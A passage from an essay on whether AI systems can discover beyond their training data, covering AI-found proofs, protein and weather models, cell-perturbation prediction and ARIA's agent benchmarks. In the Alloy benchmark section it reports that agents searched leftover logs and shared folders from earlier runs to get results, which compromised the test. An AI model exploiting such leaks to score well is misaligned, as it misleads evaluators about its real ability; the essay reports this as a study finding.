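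In larger grids, points can have even more partners at a single distance, but the number of partners per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the number does grow like a fixed power of n.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof. It starts by treating the grid point a steps across and b steps up as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Finding many points at distance 1 then means finding many numbers of size 1. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Other primes, such as 13, give more numbers of size 1.

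Adding numbers such as √5 and √13 enlarges this number system. In a larger system, one prime can split into more factors, and these give more numbers of size 1. Mathematicians had counted such numbers before, but in one fixed system at a time. The model's new step was to let the system grow with the number of points.

If f measures the size of the number system, the construction produces at most A^f points with an average of at least B^f partners each, where A and B are fixed and B is greater than 1. If A were 1,000 and B were 2, N points would have an average of at least about N^0.1 partners each, however large f became, because 2 is about 1,000^0.1. The power in the simplified proof is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed power above zero disproves the conjecture.

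Nearly everything else was already in the literature:

| Part of the proof | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A grid with many equal distances | Erdős, 1946 |
| Number systems that can grow while A and B stay fixed | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 |
| A counting argument that yields many numbers of size 1 | Similar to one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007 |
| Letting the system grow in this problem | OpenAI's model |

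Even the last part had precedents, since researchers had used the same growing systems to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. But those problems involve many dimensions, where such systems are a natural choice, while the Erdős problem is about a flat plane.

#### How new the idea was

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own. He thinks people missed it because a good mathematician was unlikely to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, expect larger number systems to help, and also know the relevant number theory. He adds that the result may disappoint some geometers because it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

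Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by how many hints an expert would need. If k bits of hints are enough to let the expert finish in time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

The first term is the amount of work needed to try every possible hint. There are about a thousand possibilities for ten bits of hints and about a trillion for forty. For this problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the known grid, and try number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that these hints are fairly short in total, because an expert could look up many of the remaining ideas. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed many more hints.

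Gowers treats originality as a matter of search. By his measure, a major new idea takes a long sequence of hints that the discoverer has to find unaided, and a system that searches faster will find longer sequences. He sees no clear sign that AI searches for them much less efficiently than people do. He would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

Sendhil Mullainathan regards the result as a real conceptual advance built on ideas already in the literature. This seems right, and it matches how Lavoisier and Darwin worked. One sign of a useful concept is that it helps with other problems. The same month, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) cited the disproof and refuted another well-known conjecture.

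The case also counts against the fourth step of the data-limit argument, that training inclines a learner towards the received view. The model's training data presumably included Erdős's opinion and many attempts to prove him right. But its written reasoning raised the possibility that number systems of enormous size were "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Jacob Tsimerman, another mathematician who examined the proof, told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians can. Quanta Magazine reports a similar case, in which AI constructed an object that was impossible according to an influential 1996 paper.

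These cases do not show that the bias is gone. The problem was to find a proof or a disproof, so disagreeing with the experts was one of two obvious options. A physicist in 1907 had no such prompt to doubt Newton's theory of gravity.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and better methods take 2^(cn) steps for some c below 1. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that c cannot be made arbitrarily small.

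According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, the number of steps in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent is n times a factor that shrinks towards zero, so for every positive c, the algorithm is faster than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant in the O, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still 1/16 when n is 2^65,536.

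Anthropic's algorithm instead turns 3-SAT into a sum over a network, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Roughly, it divides the conditions into groups and gives each group its own copies of the variables it shares with others. An equality test is 1 if two copies agree and 0 if they differ. The product of all the tests and conditions is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other choice of values, so adding up these products over all choices counts the solutions.

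The saving comes from rewriting the equality tests. For two bits a and b,

test(a = b) = ½ + ½ · (−1)^a · (−1)^b

Each term on the right separates the part that depends on a from the part that depends on b, so a computer can process the two groups separately. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites whole sets of tests together, because rewriting every test individually would produce too many terms to save any time. It expresses each set as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is quick to calculate in its own order. It then merges some groups and repeats the procedure on the smaller network. Each extra level of repetition reduces the computation per shared bit by a constant factor but squares the number of groups required.

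Both ingredients of the new method are old. Fast methods for multiplying matrices split a calculation into simple products, some with minus signs, and physicists have long saved work by processing a network in a good order. Majdoddin asked whether the new method was equivalent to one of these. With up to three groups, it does no better than splitting the calculation into products. With four groups, where each pair shares a string that can take N values, the new method needs about N^3.93 steps, while either older method alone needs at least about N⁴.

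Of the results explained so far, this comes closest to a new concept. Majdoddin names the method Signed Network Sums and treats it as a distinct type of computation. Still, one can define it entirely in older terms, just as one can define powers as repeated multiplication. The result therefore shows that a system can build a stronger tool out of familiar ones, but not that it can do without them.

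The two companies released their algorithms within about a day of each other. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the discovery of its core algorithm to 16 October, before OpenAI announced anything. As with earlier simultaneous discoveries, the timing suggests that the result was within reach of existing knowledge. But the two companies' models probably learned from much of the same text, so they are less independent than two people who have read different books.

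Neither algorithm has any practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's, even after his improvements, would beat existing methods only for problems with more than 2^8,600,000,000 variables.

People have done much of the work of making sense of the result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary 18-page proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively. Theorists also had to decide what to assume in place of the hypothesis, since hundreds of results relied on it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker assumption from 1990 can take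 over much of its role. Choosing a good assumption is part of building a framework, and a proof checker cannot test whether the choice is a good one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one line. This would limit how irregularly the primes can be distributed. In August, according to Anthropic, Claude drew on decades of earlier research to raise the minimum share of these zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

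In October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros off the critical line, but only within a fixed distance of it. The proof needed no new concepts, though Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected one to. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist whose techniques it used, said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version.

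The full proof is harder to judge. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Zvi Mowshowitz, in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), reports that Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1969 for a simpler version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses functions that are zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates the effect with a long chain of operations from an existing branch of number theory. The chain itself may turn out to be a new idea.

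*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts Terence Tao's remark in March that mathematicians value such problems partly because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The quasi-Riemann proof supplied a connection. The article reports that the full proof's length and rough state make it impossible so far to say what new ideas it offers, so nobody yet knows whether it also supplies a new type of mathematics.

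Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", named after a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in 2016. Experts first took that move for a mistake and later admired it. The comparison captures how surprising the proof was better than it captures how hard the proof is to understand. Go players could study one strange move on a familiar board, whereas mathematicians have to find the interesting steps among millions of lines of code. Their task is already getting easier. Michael Rubinstein's "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) reports that a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines was available by 25 November.

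Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. If it is correct, a person proved the same theorem at about the same time, and comparing the two proofs will show whether both needed the same ideas.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to AI companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (September 2026), they accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

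Their objection matters for discovery as well as for the culture of mathematics. Mathematicians have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected to learn new methods while finding it. A system rewarded by a checker may also produce new methods, as the algorithm for 3-SAT suggests, but it is rewarded for them only if they help with the next proof. The checker gives the same score to a proof that leads to new research as to one that nobody can follow, which is a version of Cao and Yang's verifier gap.

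One could try to reward understanding more directly, for example by preferring short proofs or definitions that shorten many proofs. A program can measure both. But length is only a rough guide, because a short proof can be obscure, and the usefulness of a good definition may become clear only with problems that nobody has stated yet.

### Whether the ability carries over to nature

A learner can therefore go far beyond its corpus where a program can check the answers. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that such success extends to other work. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Forming a new concept about nature is an open-ended task, because no program can check at the start whether the concept is good.

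Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, instead sees an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign. Williams quotes him as calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". On this view, a system that can prove it probably has abilities well beyond mathematics. Williams leaves the question open, noting that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

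The mathematical results give each side some support. A checker can verify a finished proof, but it cannot identify which approach is worth weeks of work. OpenAI's model had to choose an unpopular direction in the Erdős problem and stay with it, and that sort of judgement might help in physics too. Forecasts of what AI cannot do in mathematics have also been poor. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

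But simulation can't show whether a physical law is true, so physics lacks the reliable self-generated data that made the progress in chess and mathematics possible. A game AlphaZero plays against itself is a real game of chess, and a theorem is true if Lean accepts its proof, but a simulated planet follows whatever laws the programmers wrote down. A million years of simulated orbits under Newton's law would never have shown Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds a century. A program could have checked that Einstein's predictions followed from the equivalence principle, but only measurements could show that the principle holds for light.

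## Empirical science: predicting beyond the measurements and taking new ones

A system that studies proteins, storms or cells depends on measurements. It can predict much further beyond them in some fields than in others, and the kind of data often matters more than the amount.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven structures. Determining one structure can take a laboratory months or years. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, replacing the training set would cost about $17 billion.

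AlphaFold also used evolutionary data, searching more than two billion protein sequences for relatives of the target protein. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger. The protein may stop working unless another mutation makes the other smaller, so surviving species tend to have both changes or neither. If two positions in the chain change together across thousands of species, they probably touch. Mutation and selection have in effect tested such changes for billions of years, and biologists can collect the results cheaply by sequencing DNA. DeepMind designed the network to compare every position with every other, however far apart in the chain, which helped it learn from relatively few structures.

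Few fields have anything comparable to biology's shared archive of protein structures. Biologists agreed on a single format for structures, and journals required authors to deposit them. For many proteins, the sequence also largely determines the shape, so a model that receives the sequence has most of the information needed to predict the shape.

More data of the same kind would still help in some cases. DeepMind reported in 2021 that accuracy dropped substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and further sequencing can find more relatives. But the archive consists mostly of still pictures, many showing proteins packed into crystals. Another 170,000 pictures would reveal little about how fast a protein switches between shapes, because that requires measurements over time.

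### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters have plenty of data, but very little of it covers the most dangerous storms. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model has none of these storms to learn from. The study used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and global weather records from 1979 to 2015.

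Stronger hurricanes have lower air pressure at their centres. For one version of the model, the team removed every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. As a control, they trained another version with a quarter of the data removed at random but every strong storm kept. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in all of which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

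The control predicted these storms about as well as a version trained on everything. The version trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than those in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. It scored as well as the others on ordinary weather, so the usual tests did not reveal the problem.

Winter storms outside the tropics had supplied many examples of very low pressure, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because such storms work differently from hurricanes. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes draw it from condensing moisture.

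Training on strong hurricanes from another ocean did help. The team trained versions with strong storms removed from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These versions correctly forecast that storms in the affected ocean would strengthen, and often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the version trained on all the data. The model could therefore apply what it had learned to a new place if the training data included storms of similar strength and the same type.

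Strong hurricanes obey the same physical laws as weak ones, so a conventional forecasting program, which solves equations for moving air and heat, can produce a Category 5 storm without any examples of one. The failure was therefore largely one of inductive bias, because nothing in FourCastNet's design favoured a rule that continues below 988 hPa over one that levels off there. Even the version trained on all the data did not seem to have learned the physics. Near the centre of a real storm, the wind and the pressure differences balance in a known way, but no version's forecasts reproduced that balance.

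#### The record of DeepMind's model

Michael Lowry reports in "The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition" (September 2026) that Google DeepMind's more recent hurricane model predicted the paths of that season's storms through 6 September better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepMind's FGN model with Europe's leading physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. FGN forecast the location better for about 90% of them but tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

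This record does not contradict the experiment with withheld storms, because DeepMind left the strong storms in its training data. Predicting paths well is also little evidence of extrapolation. A hurricane's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare, and even Sun's model trained without strong storms predicted paths about as well as the one trained with them.

Hurricane strength is harder to predict, and the training data seem to matter a great deal. FGN was trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates hurricane winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's forecasts still understated these winds, as ERA5 does, even after further training on sharper data. In 2025 DeepMind reported that it had also trained its hurricane forecaster on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which may be why its strength forecasts were about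 as accurate as the official ones.

More years of weather records would help only slowly, because the world has about five to seven Category 5 storms a year. The records also can't include a storm stronger than any observed so far. Sun and colleagues think strong storms simulated by physics-based programs are a more promising source of training data. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) takes this approach, using a conventional weather model to produce detailed training data.

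### Cells with altered genes

FourCastNet at least trained on the kind of sequence it had to predict, weather followed by later weather. Many models of living cells have trained mainly on data from undisturbed cells, but biologists want to know what happens when they change a cell. In a perturbation experiment, they turn one or more genes up or down and measure the activity of thousands of others.

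Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with very simple formulas. Their first dataset came from cancer cells in which biologists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple formula just added the separate effects:

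activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

If a gene's normal activity is 5 on a logarithmic scale and rises to 6 after A and to 7 after B, the formula predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 after both. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this formula.

The formula cannot predict an interaction, where two changes together have an effect that their separate effects do not explain. Interactions make up only about 4% of the measurements, but they are what a biologist would most like a model to find. None of the seven models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicted no change.

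For single genes that were not perturbed in the training data, no deep-learning model consistently predicted the response better than the average response to perturbing the other genes. A simple linear model did, after learning from perturbations in a different type of cell. Pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit. This fits the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues that observations alone do not determine what an intervention will do.

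#### The picture in 2026

One reply is that the tests were flawed. A model can get a low average error by predicting the average response every time if most genes barely respond to a change. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* finds that deep-learning models outperform simple baselines when the scoring can reliably distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones.

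How accurate a model appears depends on the score used. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cells from unfamiliar donors. All nine models' predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the real ones, but their lists of the 50 most affected genes scored only about 0.35 for overlap with the true lists. With new drugs, two models correctly predicted about 81% of the time whether a clearly affected gene would go up or down, but their predicted changes were less than a third of the real size. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found none that consistently carried over to new cell types.

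At least one large model has now clearly beaten the simplest baseline, which is to predict the average response. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that recovered 49% of the achievable signal in 32 tests, compared with 33% for the baseline. Its training data included 15,905 different perturbations, and it learned to predict how each response deviates from the average. The team also used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Laboratory tests confirmed that some of its suggestions worked, although the effects varied between cell lines.

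More data on undisturbed cells seems to be of limited use. *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* (2026) describes 400 models trained on different amounts of such data, whose performance usually levelled off at a fraction of the data developers now use. By contrast, Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues, in *X-Cell*, collected 25.6 million cells in which biologists had turned down known genes, and found that predictions kept improving steadily with scale. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison isn't exact, but both suggest that cell models need data from interventions more than further observations.

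Recent competition results support this. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest in this field, and its *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that this year's models had to predict responses in cell types they had no perturbation data for. Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencers, attributed its win to its own very large collection of cell data. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all relied on real experiments.

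Even a model that predicts effects well may not have a world model of the cell. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports a test in which three models built to predict effects had to work backward from a response to the gene that caused it. They did little better than chance.

### What choosing experiments adds

The main reply to the data-limit argument is that the available data need not be fixed. A system that can order new measurements can learn from more than its training data, which removes the argument's first step. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) goes further and argues that such a system is necessary. Discovery requires knowing what happens when someone intervenes in the thing being studied, and Duraisamy argues that a learner must gain this knowledge by acting on the world or on a reliable causal model of it.

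He supports this partly with Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This argument is weak because the theorem is about proofs, and connecting a computer to a laboratory would not change what the computer can prove. The earlier example of the lamp and the bell supports his claim better, because two different worlds produce the same observations until somebody switches the lamp on.

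An experimenter can also learn much faster by choosing each measurement based on earlier results. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at one of 1,000 possible doses, each equally likely, and one test shows whether a given dose is toxic. Testing the middle dose rules out half of the possibilities, and testing the middle of what remains halves them again. Ten tests are enough to find the threshold, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Testing ten doses picked at random would leave about 167 possibilities on average. A given result is equally informative whether or not an experimenter chose the test, so the gain comes from choosing tests that together rule out more possibilities.

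### Agents that experiment in simulated worlds

In June, the British research funding agency ARIA tested whether AI agents can choose experiments well enough to discover unfamiliar laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a team of agents. An explorer makes the first observations. A theorist then proposes several hypotheses and experiments, a director chooses an experiment, and a technician runs it with simulated instruments. These last three agents repeat their steps until the director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. When the notes grow too long, another agent condenses them.

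ARIA built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on earth. Other language models judged how many of the rules each submitted theory contained. These are the best results from three attempts by two models:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 in each | At most 3 in each |

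GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the roughly 25 rules. Scores had risen significantly over the previous six months, but ecology, genetics and physics each had rules that no model found.

ARIA did not penalise false rules, so an agent could improve its score by submitting many guesses. This was generous, because a scientist who announced five true laws among twenty false ones would have made little progress. But the scoring was also strict, because a partly correct rule received no credit.

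The benchmark is good evidence against the claim that a language model can only repeat rules from its training data, but weaker evidence that it can form new concepts. Everything in the five worlds was observable, so the agents did not have to infer that something invisible existed, which the models in Wiemann and Smith's tests consistently failed to do. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of future training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules needed new concepts or only unfamiliar combinations of old ones. ARIA itself leaves open whether models can invent new categories.

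#### The Alloy benchmark and the old logs

ARIA's second benchmark, Alloy, was an engineering problem. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds, which interacted in unexpected ways, into the best possible material. A perfect material earned 100 points, and each experiment deducted points from the score. In the simplest setup, the agents could only use the instruments. In others, they could also write their own programs, keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs, or do both. ARIA ran each setup 50 times.

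These additions brought surprisingly little benefit and did not reliably make the models better at deciding what to try. Sometimes an agent wrote a useful program for choosing the next mixture, and sometimes it got stuck in a long debugging cycle. Stored strategies could also be out of date.

In early runs, agents sometimes looked for records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules themselves. ARIA had left old logs and shared folders where they could find them. Reading earlier results is sensible in real research, but here it was leakage because the attempts were no longer independent. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another.

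### Robots, real materials and new proteins

A real laboratory is a more demanding test than a simulation because nobody has written down its rules. The best-known example with published results is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. Computer calculations supplied a list of compounds predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested how to make each one, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the product from its X-ray pattern. If too little of the target had formed, the system used the failed result to propose a new recipe and tried again.

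The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It made 35 of them with recipes based on the literature, and the other six with recipes it devised after its first attempts had produced none of the target. By this count, learning from its own experiments let the system make compounds that imitating published work had not, but most of its success came from existing knowledge.

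In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. One of their main objections was that the calculations gave every element its own fixed places in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same places at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Chemists have long understood such disorder, but the program that interpreted the results left it out of its list of possible products, so repeating the experiments would not have corrected the mistake.

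Protein design has a clearer test, which is whether the new protein binds to its target. In "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. UA.News reported in "OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets" (November 2026) that about 11% of the designs bound.

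An 11% success rate is useful when tests are cheap. If each design had an independent 11% chance of success, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90). But these proteins are new examples of a familiar kind of molecule, and people chose the targets and defined success. Binding is also only the first of many properties a useful drug needs.

### Simulators as a source of experience

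Experiments are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient for a system to gain experience in a simulator instead. Zahavy proposes simulators as a remedy for language models' lack of a body. A model that could act in a simulated world might notice what Einstein imagined about falling. Whether this would work depends on where the simulator's rules come from.

A simulator that has learned from data inherits the limits of that data. In a version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms, the central pressure of simulated hurricanes almost never falls much below 980 hPa. A second model trained in that simulator would learn that hurricanes cannot get much stronger than this. More training would reinforce the false rule, because each simulated storm would look like further evidence for it.

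A simulator built from known physics avoids this problem but contains only known physics. A model given a simulator based on the physics of 1907 would find that objects float in a freely falling lift, as Einstein realised, because Newton's theory already implies this. But the programmers would also have to decide how light behaves. Most physicists then thought that gravity had no effect on light, so a beam crossing the falling lift would travel straight and appear from inside to bend upwards. In a lift drifting through empty space, the beam would not appear to bend. The model could therefore tell the two lifts apart by experiment, and would correctly conclude that the equivalence principle is false in its world. The simulator would provide the experience that Zahavy thinks models need, but that experience would be evidence against Einstein's theory.

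Such simulators can still be very useful for working out what known laws imply. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to the conditions around Hurricane Fiona in 2022 that would have made it turn west into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Planners could prepare for such a storm even though nobody has observed one. But Duraisamy warns that simulations introduce their own biases, so forecasters would still need to compare these storms with real ones where they can.

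A simulator can also help to reveal new physics by failing to match real measurements, as calculations from Newton's theory did with Mercury's orbit.

### Choosing experiments without the right concept

Access to a laboratory removes the limit of fixed data, but somebody still has to decide what to measure. A standard way to choose is to pick the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information:

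expected gain = uncertainty before the experiment − average uncertainty after it

The uncertainty here is about which hypothesis on a list is right. An experiment has zero expected gain if every hypothesis on the list predicts the same result. By this formula, most physicists in 1934 would have considered it a waste of time to look for large fragments of uranium nuclei, although the search would have led to the discovery of fission. An experimenter who applies the formula correctly can therefore skip an experiment that would show every hypothesis on the list to be wrong.

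One remedy is to spend part of the budget on experiments not motivated by any hypothesis, or on measuring familiar things more precisely. Penzias and Wilson found the excess noise in their receiver this way, without a theory of the early universe. An automated laboratory could do a lot of this work if its software reports results that fit none of its explanations.

The history of scurvy shows how far an experimenter can get without the right concept. In 1747 James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, divided 12 sick sailors into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind had no concept of a vitamin, but he chose a good experiment and got the right answer. He then recommended preserving the juice by heating it for hours, which destroys much of the vitamin C. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy replaced lemons with West Indian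 limes, which contain much less of it. Many doctors thought the acid cured scurvy, so they had little reason to check.

The next major advance came partly by luck. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs grain to study a different disease, and the animals developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, unlike most animals, do not make their own vitamin C, so researchers could use them to test quickly which foods prevent scurvy. The experiments then helped produce the concept.

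A robot laboratory might have found Lind's mistake without the concept, by testing fresh and heated juice from several kinds of fruit. But trying everything becomes impractical as the number of possible causes grows. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the juice was heated or stored in copper, have more than a billion combinations. Testing the conditions one at a time takes only about thirty experiments, but misses any that matter only in combination. A chemist who suspects that the juice contains a fragile substance can start by testing the effect of heat.
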